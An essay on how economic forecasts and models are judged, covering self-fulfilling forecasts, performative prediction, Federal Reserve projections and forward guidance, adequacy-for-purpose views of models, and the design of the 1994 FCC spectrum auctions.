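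Sometimes more than one forecast can come true if people believe it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from people who do the same, such as depositors in a bank run. If depositors withdraw their money only when they expect most others to, the forecasts "nobody will withdraw" and "everybody will withdraw" both come true when believed. The authorities therefore can't use accuracy to choose which one to publish, even though the second destroys the bank.

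The 1954 result influenced John Muth, who proposed rational expectations in 1961. Traders who know the grain equation will expect a 2 percent rise without an agency to tell them, so a rational expectation is in effect a self-consistent forecast that people make for themselves. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), Muth built on the proofs of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, though Modigliani and Simon were known to view rational expectations negatively.

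### How much the proofs settle

The proofs show that Morgenstern was wrong to think a public forecast must defeat itself. But they establish only that a correct forecast exists, not what it is, so Grunberg and Modigliani went too far in concluding that the main difficulties of predicting social events are those of private prediction.

Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster has to know R, including how much people will believe the forecast. Suppose only half the grain traders believe the agency and the rest still expect no change. The equation is then y = 1 + 0.25f, and the self-consistent forecast is 1.33 percent. An agency that publishes 2 percent, thinking that everyone believes it, will see a rise of 1.5 percent. It could correct the error by revising the forecast repeatedly, but each miss may reduce the number of traders who believe the next one.

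Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of many markets under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Critics have also doubted that responses are continuous. With a cutoff like the one in Wisconsin's early warning system, a tiny change in a student's score can produce a large change in treatment. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives an example in which such a jump rules out any correct forecast. An event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or lower, and one point below it if the forecast is higher.

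Perdomo answers much of the worry about continuity by showing that a forecaster can choose between forecasts at random. Someone who tosses a coin to decide between publishing 50 percent and publishing slightly more will be right on average, because the errors cancel. He proves that when outcomes lie within fixed limits, forecasters can always find such randomised forecasts efficiently from data, however abruptly people respond.

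But these forecasts may be of little use. In the example, the forecaster announces roughly 50 percent every time, and the event happens half the time. If we score the event as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the average squared error is about 0.25. If the forecaster had always announced 0, the event would have happened 1 percent of the time, and the average squared error would have been 0.01. The forecasts that are right on average have a larger squared error than any others the forecaster could have published.

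### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave names to the two standards that conflict in this example. They were writing about machine learning models, which firms routinely refit as new data come in, but their definitions apply equally to a single published number. The performative risk of a forecast is its expected error on the outcomes that follow its own publication. With squared error, and in Pearl's notation for an action that sets a variable, this is

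PR(f) = E[(y − f)² | do(f)].

A forecast is performatively optimal if no other forecast has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if the outcomes that follow its publication are ones that no other forecast would fit better. A forecaster can check stability using only data collected after publication, by seeing whether another forecast would have fit them better. Checking optimality requires counterfactual knowledge of what would have happened if the forecaster had published something else.

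In the grain example, suppose that larger forecasts also attract speculators, who make prices more erratic. The average price rise is still 1 + 0.5f, but the outcomes now vary around it with a variance of 0.5f². The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the average miss:

PR(f) = 0.5f² + (1 − 0.5f)².

| Published forecast | Average price rise | Variance | Square of average miss | Expected squared error |
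|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 4/3 | 1.67 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The stable forecast is still 2. It is right on average, and no other number better fits the outcomes that follow it. But its expected squared error is 2, three times the optimal forecast's error of 2/3. The optimal forecast is too low by two thirds of a point on average, but its squared error is smaller because it keeps the speculators away.

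An agency that published 2/3 would have trouble defending it, because a critic could point out that prices rise by 1.33 percent on average and recommend that number instead. Following this advice would raise the expected squared error from 0.67 to 1. Repeated corrections of this kind would lead the agency back to 2, the least accurate forecast in the table.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce error. A forecaster can learn, by fitting the existing data better, or steer, by changing the outcomes so that they are easier to forecast. An agency that has been publishing a forecast of 2 can't discover the advantage of 2/3 by learning, because on its existing data a forecast of 2/3 has an expected squared error of 3.78. The error falls to 0.67 only after the agency publishes the lower number and the market becomes less volatile.

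### Why accuracy can reward the wrong forecast

Steering is harmless in the grain example, and may even be welcome, but a forecaster can also improve a score by causing harm. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) studies how to score experts whose forecasts change the probability of an event, and gives inflation as an example where forecasts can be self-fulfilling. In its model, a forecast pulls the true probability partway towards itself.

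For example, suppose that inflation has a 60 percent chance of exceeding 3 percent, and that a famous expert's forecast moves the probability halfway towards the published figure. The expert's penalty is the squared error. An honest forecast of 60 percent leaves the probability unchanged, and the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the expert instead announces that high inflation is certain, its probability rises to 80 percent and the expected penalty falls to 0.20. Exaggerating therefore improves the expert's expected score while making high inflation more likely.

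Palacio-Vera points out that if people act on predictions, a false prediction may come true and a correct one may fail. Test results are then hard to interpret, which matters for the view that economists should judge models by their forecasts. In the example of the invented bank, a theory that the bank is doomed could pass its test only because depositors had read about it.

A self-defeating forecast creates the opposite problem. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures. The forecast may later appear far off, largely because of those measures.

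Suppose that a disease will infect 10,000 people if nobody takes precautions, and that every 1,000 cases in the published forecast lead people to take precautions that prevent 800:

cases = 10,000 − 0.8 × forecast.

If the health agency publishes 10,000, only 2,000 people fall ill and the forecast is wrong by 8,000. If it publishes the self-consistent forecast of 5,556, exactly that many fall ill. The second forecast is perfectly accurate, but it leads to 3,556 more infections than the first.

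The agency can avoid much of this conflict by stating its assumption, since "10,000 cases if nobody takes precautions" can be true even if 2,000 people fall ill. But the number of infections alone can't confirm that counterfactual. A critic could reply that the disease would never have infected more than 2,000 people. To answer, the agency would need separate evidence about how the disease spreads and how much the precautions reduced transmission.

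Forecast accuracy still matters in general, because most forecasters have little influence. If forecasts had a tenth of the effect on grain prices, so that y = 1 + 0.05f and the standard deviation of prices was a tenth as large, the stable forecast would be 1.053 and the optimal one 1.047. Their errors would be practically equal. Perdomo and colleagues likewise prove that, under fairly standard conditions, stable and optimal models are close when the data respond only weakly to the model. The problem is serious for forecasters whom many people believe, especially those who also control part of the outcome.

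### Federal Reserve projections: forecasts or intentions?

A central bank's forecasts can affect the outcomes they predict. Four times a year, the members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee, the FOMC, publish projections of inflation, growth and unemployment, along with the interest rates they consider appropriate. Investors call the chart of these rates the dot plot because each dot shows one official's view.

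Steil and Schuster (2026) analyzed the Fed's inflation projections in *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. They found that the committee's median projections for two and three years ahead are almost always very close to the Fed's 2 percent target, and concluded that the projections have virtually no predictive content beyond one year.

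One reading is that the Fed is bad at forecasting. Steil argued in July 2026 that decades of evidence show its inflation forecasts are less accurate than those of private forecasters. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, takes a similar view and thinks the dot plot is probably more trouble than it is worth.

Steil and Schuster offer another reading, that the longer projections state where policymakers want to take inflation. This fits how officials make the projections. Each official assumes that the Fed will follow the policy he or she considers appropriate, which would normally bring inflation back to the target within a few years. Similarly, someone who sets a good thermostat to 20 degrees will forecast a room temperature of 20 degrees whatever the weather.

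A statement of intent can help to bring about the outcome it describes. Suppose that firms raise prices partly in line with the central bank's projection f, so that

inflation = 1.5 + 0.5f.

If the bank publishes its target of 2 percent and does nothing else, inflation is 2.5 percent. It could publish an accurate forecast of 3, but inflation would then be 3. It could also publish 2 and raise the interest rate enough to lower the 1.5 in the equation to 1. The equation is then the same as the one for grain prices, and a forecast of 2 comes true. The forecast helps hold inflation down because people believe it, but it is correct only because the bank also raises the interest rate.

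The two readings therefore call for different evidence. A projection that never varies can't help anyone tell high-inflation years from low-inflation years, but it may still be the best available forecast if policy is succeeding. That would have been true for much of the period after 1992, when a constant would have predicted inflation about as well as the Fed's staff did. If the projections are intentions, the evidence needed is whether the Fed set interest rates at a level that could reasonably be expected to bring inflation to 2 percent.

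The second reading is more convincing for projections two and three years ahead. Interest rates take time to affect inflation, so officials can do little about the next few months, and their errors over that period are ordinary forecasting errors. Even at the longer horizons, repeated misses in the same direction would be hard to excuse, because they would mean that officials had misjudged either inflation or the policy needed to control it. Steil and Schuster have a further objection that holds on either reading. Presenting an aspiration as a forecast hides how uncertain inflation is, and how officials would respond if keeping prices stable conflicted with their other goal of maximum employment.

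### The argument over forward guidance

The interest rate projections raise the problem of steering more directly, because the officials who make them also vote on the rate. Steil and Schuster argue that officials have an incentive to vote so that their own forecasts come true, even after newer data have discredited them. Suppose an official has projected a rate of 3 percent, and new data then show that 4 percent would be better. Voting for 3.5 percent would halve the official's forecast error but make policy worse. A good record of forecasting interest rates could therefore reflect either foresight or reluctance to change course.

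Forward guidance is a central bank's statement about what it will probably do with interest rates. Central banks used it heavily after the 2008 financial crisis, when short-term rates were close to zero and could hardly go lower. If people expected rates to stay low for longer, long-term rates would fall and spending would rise. Forward guidance is meant to change the economy, so judging it only by its accuracy would miss its purpose.

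According to the reporter Andrea Shalal, the same promises to keep rates steady stopped the Fed from acting quickly when inflation rose in 2021 and 2022. This gives some support to Steil and Schuster's worry, although an explicit promise by the whole committee binds officials more tightly than a dot on a chart.

Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Fed in May 2026, has moved away from the practice. At his first meeting, in June, the committee unanimously adopted a shorter statement that gave no hint of its next steps. Warsh also declined to submit a rate projection, so only 18 of the 19 officials gave one (Saphir, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*, 2026). At a conference soon afterwards, the heads of the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada expressed reservations about forward guidance (Kitco, *IMF says hopes to engage on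 central banks' changes to forward guidance*, 2026).

Practice elsewhere is more mixed. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements, found that fewer central banks now describe their likely policy in words, but more publish their own rate projections, often alongside alternative scenarios. The Fed was still releasing economic projections in September 2026.

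A central bank that says less still influences expectations. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), told Shalal that moving away from strong forms of guidance was "entirely appropriate". But he doubted that a central bank can ever avoid giving guidance, since markets will form a view anyway. If the Fed stopped publishing the dots, investors would still try to infer the path of rates from speeches and votes, and might do so less accurately.

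In *Current Issues in Forward Guidance*, an IMF note that gives his own views, Adrian (2026) distinguishes committing to a future path of interest rates from communicating forecasts and the central bank's reaction function, or policy rule. Commitments that suited a time of weak demand became harmful when supply shocks pushed up prices. So he wants central banks to use scenarios to explain how policy would change under different conditions, rather than organise their communication around a single path.

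The difference between a central bank's interest rate forecast and its stated rule for setting the rate matters when inflation differs from what was expected. Suppose a bank expects inflation of 2 percent and an interest rate of 3 percent, and says it will raise the rate by 1.5 points for every point of inflation above 2. Inflation then turns out to be 4 percent, so the bank raises the rate to 6 percent. Both forecasts were badly wrong, but the bank described its own behaviour exactly. A firm that had relied on the forecast of 3 percent would have been unprepared, while one that had planned around the rule would have known what to expect as soon as it saw inflation rising.

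Adrian's proposal also reduces the incentive that worries Steil and Schuster. An official who has published how they would respond to inflation can raise rates when inflation rises without appearing to break a promise. But the public can check this description only if the bank states it precisely and conditions vary enough to test it. If a bank says only that it will respond to the data, people have very little to plan on and no way to show that the statement was wrong.

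## Judging a model by its purpose

A central bank may forecast its interest rate badly but describe its policy rule exactly, so whether its statements are useful to a firm depends on which of the two the firm needs. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that no single standard, such as accurate forecasts or correct structure, makes a model good. They hold that we should ask whether a model is good enough for a stated use.

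Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, develops this view with examples mostly from environmental science. Scientists usually know from the start that a model is false as a description, so a good match with data can't show that it is true. A match can also lead people to trust the model in general, including on questions for which nobody has tested it. Parker proposes testing the narrower hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

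A model is adequate in a single instance if using it achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if that use is very likely to achieve the purpose. A lucky forecast meets only the first definition. A type of use includes the users, their method and their circumstances, so very accurate equations may be inadequate for explaining something if they are too complicated for their users to see what matters. The purpose also determines which errors matter. Offsetting errors, like those in McFadden's BART forecast, are harmless to someone who needs only the total. The view resembles Reiss's instrumentalism, although Parker counts accurate representation among a model's possible purposes.

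Parker's main example is a model of the Rhine delta that Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues built to compare Dutch water policies up to the end of the century. They couldn't wait until 2100 to test it, so they checked that it included the relevant variables, ran fast enough to compare many policies and correctly showed whether past water levels had crossed the thresholds for serious damage. They also altered the dikes in the model and asked experts whether the resulting change in flood damage was plausible. Parker observes that they did not explain why passing these checks was enough.

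### Can a failed model always find an easier purpose?

Parker considers the worry that we often can't tell whether a model is adequate for a difficult purpose, such as predicting the climate decades ahead within a given margin of error. She replies that evaluators can look for an easier, related purpose, such as showing which changes in climate are possible. This advice is sensible, but it suggests an objection to judging models by their purpose. Every model is adequate for something, so its defenders can answer any failure by naming a less demanding use.

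In *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2022) give examples of economists changing a model's stated purpose when it is challenged. Expected utility theory began as an account of how people choose between risky options, and Leonard Savage gave it its classic set of axioms. According to legend, Maurice Allais presented Savage with some choices at a Paris conference in 1952, and Savage's own answers violated the theory. Savage replied the next day that his axioms could help him correct his mistakes, so he was now treating the theory as a guide to how people should choose. Gilboa and colleagues add that an economist facing an aggressive audience may present a model as "merely an exercise" instead of an explanation.

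A modeller can legitimately change a model's purpose if they also give up the old one. Savage's theory may be good advice, but someone who defends it as advice can't then use it to forecast what investors will do. Parker's approach supports this rule, because evidence that a model is adequate for one use doesn't automatically show that it is adequate for another. But the rule works only if modellers state the use, and a result that would count as failure, before they see how the model performs.

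Users who change a model's purpose without noticing are harder to deal with. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard when different people produce and use a data model. Her example comes from research on microbes, but the trust in the Smets–Wouters model's policy counterfactuals showed that economics has the same problem.

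Climate scientists have sometimes judged models separately for each purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they excluded some models, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. Economists could do the same if each model came with a record of the uses it had been tested for and whether it passed. Haavelmo's older standard is still valuable when nobody can foresee how a model will be used, because a relationship that holds under many kinds of change is likely to serve more purposes than one that holds under few.

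### Five kinds of macroeconomic model

Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, applied this idea to macroeconomics in *On the future of macroeconomic models* (2018). He thought that DSGE models were flawed but worth improving, and that economists also need other kinds of model. He called the goal of fully integrating the different kinds "counterproductive". The table lists his five kinds, and the last column gives a possible test that each could fail.

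| Kind of model | Purpose | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Making a theoretical point that matters for many other models | The point depends on an incidental assumption |
| Core (DSGE) | Giving economists a common basis for theoretical discussion | Economists who start from something else make more progress on the same questions |
| Policy | Estimating the effects of policy changes | Its estimates disagree with experiments or with the effects of identified policy shocks |
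| Toy | Teaching, and a quick first look at a question | Its answers usually have the wrong sign when someone works out the details |
| Forecasting | Predicting outcomes | A naive model predicts new data better |

The forecasting test is the easiest to apply. For policy models, Blanchard's standard differs from the test in the table. Mainly Macro (2016) quotes him as writing that these models "must fit the data closely" and need not be "religious" about deriving every equation from individual decisions. The blogger agrees but suspects that many academics don't. A close fit protects against theories that ignore the facts, but it is not enough for a policy model, since S = 3A and S = 3D both fit the toy firm's records perfectly.

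Core models are the hardest to test. In *The Need for Different Classes of Macroeconomic Models* (2017), Blanchard wrote that theoretical models "cannot, and thus should not, fit reality closely", so a poor fit doesn't count against them. Testing them by results requires economists to try alternatives, which they may not do while one kind of model is the accepted core. A critic in Equitable Growth's *There Is an Old Joke About Economists, Keys, and Lampposts* would keep the other four kinds and stop building DSGE models. INET's *The future of macroeconomics* reports that a group of papers from 2020 would downgrade DSGE models from core to toy. This could be another case of economists giving a model in trouble an easier purpose. But if they take the downgrade seriously, DSGE models lose an important use, because nobody should set interest rates with a toy model.

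### The spectrum auctions of 1994

Models are harder to sort by purpose when a policy draws on theory, experiments and practical knowledge at once. The best-studied case is the sale of radio licences by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie recount in *The Greatest Auction in History* that the FCC first awarded licences through hearings, which could take years, and then by lotteries, which drew nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences. In August 1993 a new law let it hold auctions and gave it a year to start. Revenue was less important to Congress than having firms use the spectrum efficiently and having some licences go to small firms and to firms owned by women or minorities.

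Thousands of licences were for sale, and the value of each depended on which others the buyer held, since a phone company wants to cover neighbouring areas. McAfee and colleagues give the example of a bidder who values each of two items at $1 but the pair at $3. If the seller auctions them one after the other, the bidder might pay $2 for the first, hoping to get the second for $1. If the price of the second then reaches $2, the bidder loses $1 whether they buy it, paying $4 in total for a pair worth $3, or stop with a $1 item that cost $2.

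Selling all the licences at the same time reduces this problem, because bidders can see the prices of the other licences while they bid. But it also gives every bidder a reason to wait and see what the others offer, and if they all wait, nobody bids. Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, who were advising a phone company, solved this with an activity rule. A bidder counted as active on a licence if it made a new bid or already held the highest one. A bidder who hoped to win 12 licences had to be active on about 4 in each round of the first phase, 8 in the second and all 12 in the third.

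On other questions, theory supported more than one answer. In an open auction, bidders see their rivals' bids and can revise their own. This makes them less afraid of the winner's curse, the tendency for the winner to be whoever has most overestimated the prize, so they bid more. But open bidding also makes collusion easier, because members of a cartel can see who is cheating and punish them at once. Theory didn't show which effect was larger, so the designers chose open bidding as a matter of judgement.

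They also had to decide whether to accept bids on packages of licences. Package bids protect a buyer from winning only some of the licences it needs, but they also cause problems. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) illustrates one with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction in its background paper for Milgrom and Wilson's Nobel prize. This auction charges each winner the loss that its presence causes the other bidders, and it gives the items to those who value them most if everyone bids honestly.

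Suppose bidder 1 would pay 2 for licences A and B together and nothing for either alone, while bidder 2 would pay 1 for the pair. If both bid honestly, bidder 1 wins and pays 1. But bidder 2 can bid 2 for A and, under a false name, 2 for B. These bids win because they total 4. The auction charges each winning bid the amount by which it lowers the total value of the other winning bids. That total is 2 with or without the bid for A, so the price of A is zero, and the same is true of B. Bidder 2 gets both licences free, although bidder 1 values them twice as much. The example comes from a 1997 report to the FCC, so it didn't influence the original decision to accept bids only on single licences.

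### What the laboratory added

Alexandrova and Northcott's *Progress in Economics* emphasises the work of Charles Plott, an experimental economist at Caltech. In his laboratory, researchers told each student what a set of imaginary licences was worth to him or her, and the students then bid for them. The researchers could check whether the licences went to the right people, which is impossible in a real auction because firms keep their valuations secret.

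The results often surprised the designers. In some auctions, bidders who no longer wanted an item stayed in to push up the price for a rival, at the risk of winning it. The resulting bubbles were larger when people could tell who was still bidding, which the click of a key or the blink of a screen might reveal. Plott knew of no theory that accounted for this. The effect of a rule also depended on the other rules and on the software, so his team had to test each combination. They paid students to look for ways to wreck the auction, and wrote a second program to check the FCC's calculations.

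The first auction opened in July 1994 and ran smoothly. Winning bids in the seven auctions up to 1996 totalled about $20 billion. *Auctioning the Airwaves* gives two official forecasts, one of $1.3 billion to $5.7 billion and one of $12.6 billion. Similar licences sold for similar prices, many firms assembled neighbouring areas, and there was little resale in the following years. These results are encouraging, but they are only indirect evidence that the licences went to the firms that valued them most. Alexandrova and Northcott cite a critic, Edward Nik-Khah, who argues that the auctions succeeded only in raising money. In a Kent Clark Center poll of economists, Robert Hall remarked that most of the social benefit came from moving spectrum out of low-value uses into the open market. If he is right, the choice between auction formats mattered less than the decision to sell.

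### Who deserves the credit?

In *Analyzing the Airwaves Auction*, McAfee and McMillan (1996) present the auction's design as a case study in applying economic theory. They write that the FCC chose the new format "because theorists predicted it would induce more competitive bidding" and a better match of licences to firms. McMillan had advised the FCC on the auction, and McAfee had advised a bidder.

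Alexandrova and Northcott reply that nobody derived the auction's design from theory. No model covered the whole auction. The existing models assumed perfectly rational bidders with unlimited budgets, and most dealt with the sale of a single item. Nobody could work out what would happen without those assumptions. The designers also could not use the method that Cartwright's account of causes would suggest, adding up the known effects of separate rules, because those effects changed depending on which rules were combined.

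They propose that a model in such a case supplies an "open formula", a sentence with a blank in it:

In situation x, feature F causes behaviour B.

Auction theory suggested, for example, that open bidding overcomes the winner's curse under some conditions, but it did not show which real conditions were sufficient. The designers had to find, in the laboratory, a set of rules and software with which open bidding worked. On this reading, the auction's success is evidence for that particular design and not for the models that inspired it. Northcott (2021), in *Economic theory and empirical science*, adds that New Zealand and Australia had much the same theory available, but their auctions went badly.

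This reading is right about what justified the final design, and the prize committee's paper partly supports it by acknowledging that standard theory "could only provide basic insights". But the reading gives theory too little credit. The designers reasoned that bidders would all wait, and they devised the activity rule to prevent this before anyone had run the auction. Anyone who had worked through the simple theory of the foreign auctions could also have foreseen their failures. In New Zealand, a student bid $5 for a television licence in an auction where the winner paid the second-highest bid, and paid nothing because nobody else had bid. In Switzerland in 2000, only four bidders remained for four licences, so nobody had to outbid anyone, and the licences sold for a fifteenth of what the government had hoped for.

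Northcott takes the Swiss case as evidence that designs don't transfer easily between countries. Yet the FCC's format became the standard way of selling spectrum, with versions in Canada, Germany, India and many other countries. His view that causal relations in economics are generally fragile is also hard to reconcile with his praise for the experiments, which tested the design on students. The FCC's bidders were large companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars, so the tests could justify the design only if students and companies responded to auction rules in some of the same ways.

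### Making the conditions hold

The auction designers used models differently from forecasters and from people who advise on policy within an existing system. If people didn't behave as a model assumed, the designers could change the rules those people faced, whereas a forecaster would usually change the model. According to Alexandrova and Northcott, the designers added some rules purely to make bidders behave as an efficient auction required.

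Auction models normally assume that the winner pays. Australia's 1993 sale of satellite television licences required no deposits, and bidders could withdraw winning bids without penalty. McAfee, in *Auction Design for the Real World*, reports that withdrawals cut the price of one licence from A$212 million to A$117 million and another from A$177 million to A$77 million. The FCC took a payment from bidders in advance and deducted penalties from it if they withdrew, which made the models' assumption much closer to true.

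This is related to Haavelmo's idea that a structural relation holds under conditions that somebody could conceivably reproduce. The designers set out to produce such conditions. No rule can give a company perfect rationality or an unlimited budget, so where the designers couldn't make a model's assumption true, they looked for other conditions that would lead to the same result.

A model used in this way needs its own kind of test. If the auction had failed with every rule in place and working, that would have cast serious doubt on the idea that open bidding reduces the winner's curse, at least for auctions of that type. A failure caused by a software crash would have been no evidence against it. The method also requires someone with the power to write and enforce rules. An auctioneer can exclude a bidder who won't pay a deposit, but a central bank can't exclude households that form their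 expectations in the wrong way.

### Imaginary worlds

Many economic models are not built for such practical uses. George Akerlof's model of the used car market is a famous example. In a version with invented numbers, car owners know what their cars are worth to them, and these values are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000. Buyers would pay 20 percent more than the owner's value for any car, but they can't tell good cars from bad. At a price of $5,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $2,500 on average to their owners and $3,000 to buyers, so nobody will pay $5,000. The same problem arises at any other price p, because the cars for sale are worth at most 0.6p on average to buyers. No cars are sold, even though every sale would benefit both sides.

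Akerlof's model of the used-car market, in which hidden information destroys trade, is plainly wrong as a forecast, because people buy used cars every day. It doesn't estimate the effect of a policy either. Robert Sugden, whose view Alexandrova and Northcott discuss, thinks such a model describes a "credible world", an imaginary economy that we can accept as a way the real one could be. If the imaginary economy seems to work much as ours does, we take seriously the idea that hidden information has a similar effect here.

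Alexandrova and Northcott object that we can judge credibility only by what we already believe. They point out that nobody's prior beliefs could have shown which auction design would work best. This is a good reason not to base a policy on credibility alone. The objection matters less if the model is meant to suggest an idea for someone else to test, and they accept that credibility can help decide which ideas are worth testing.

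Gilboa and colleagues offer another account, in which a model serves as an analogy. Their example is the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. A model in which both care only about money implies that the first will offer almost nothing and the second will accept. In experiments, people often behave differently. If the model is a general rule, the experiments refute it. But if it is one case among many, the experiments are further cases and don't refute it. An economist advising on a negotiation over millions of dollars can then ask whether the situation is more like the model or more like the experiments.

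This view describes well how economists talk, but it makes a model very hard to refute. Applying the model depends entirely on the economist's judgement of how closely a situation resembles it, and the model provides little guidance on that. One could still test the practice by checking whether economists who reason from a particular model predict new situations better than those who don't.

### Models as criticism

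Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics*, suggest using models to criticize reasoning, a purpose with a clearer standard of success. Suppose a government estimates the revenue from a new tax by multiplying the tax rate by current sales. An economist can point out that people will probably buy less once the tax raises the price. This exposes a gap in the government's reasoning, even if the economist can't say how much revenue the tax will bring in.

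In the market that illustrated Marschak's commodity tax, buyers purchased 11 units at a price of 11 before the government imposed a 20 percent tax. An official who assumed that nothing else would change would expect revenue of 0.2 × 11 × 11 = 24.2. After the tax, producers sold 10 units at 10 each, so the tax raised only 0.2 × 10 × 10 = 20. An economist needs the demand and supply curves to calculate the 20, but can see without them that the official has no good reason to expect 24.2.

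Gilboa and colleagues make the distinction precise by starting from the fact that an economist can usually represent a real situation in several acceptable ways. A theory predicts an outcome if the outcome follows under all of them. Economists can use the theory to criticise an argument if the argument works under only some of them or none. For example, game theory makes no single prediction about the ultimatum game, because a model in which people care about fairness is as acceptable as one in which they care only about money. But economists can still use it to show that a prediction of very low offers depends on assuming that people care only about money.

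Economists can protect a theory by accepting ever more ways of applying it. If any behaviour is compatible with some version of people's tastes, the theory rules out nothing and can't be used to criticise anything. Gilboa and colleagues recognise this danger and leave the limits to common sense. They quote the psychologist Amos Tversky's remark that theories are not refuted but "embarrassed".

Northcott argues that the central goal of economics must be empirical success, which for him includes prediction, intervention and the explanation of past events. Other goals matter too, but they depend on this one, and he would not accept criticism, analogy or understanding as a substitute for it. A feeling of understanding is no evidence that an explanation is correct. If an imaginary world merely shows how something could happen, it is valuable for suggesting hypotheses, and economists should ask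 whether they could get equally good hypotheses with fewer resources.

Gilboa and colleagues have a partial answer. They think economists value understanding because it prepares them for new problems with few comparable observations, such as a financial crisis. That is a claim about future predictions, so Northcott's standard still applies. Someone would have to show that economists who understand more do better when a new problem arrives.

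A model used for criticism can more plausibly be judged without regard to its record of prediction, because a single possible case is enough to refute a universal statement. Akerlof's imaginary market refutes the claim that competition always leads to every mutually beneficial trade, and would do so even if no real market had ever collapsed in this way. The example of the false-name bids likewise refutes the claim that a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction always gives licences to those who value them most.

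Most advice concerns what will probably happen, not what must always happen. An official could agree that a tax might reduce sales but reply that in this market it won't. To answer, the economist needs evidence about how buyers respond to prices, and Northcott's standard then applies in full. He would like economists to put more of their effort into gathering such evidence, and they have already shifted somewhat in that direction. He cites a finding that the share of purely theoretical papers in the five most prestigious economics journals fell from 57 percent in 1983 to 19 percent in 2011. The right share is hard to determine, because a model may lead to a good auction rule decades after someone wrote it down.
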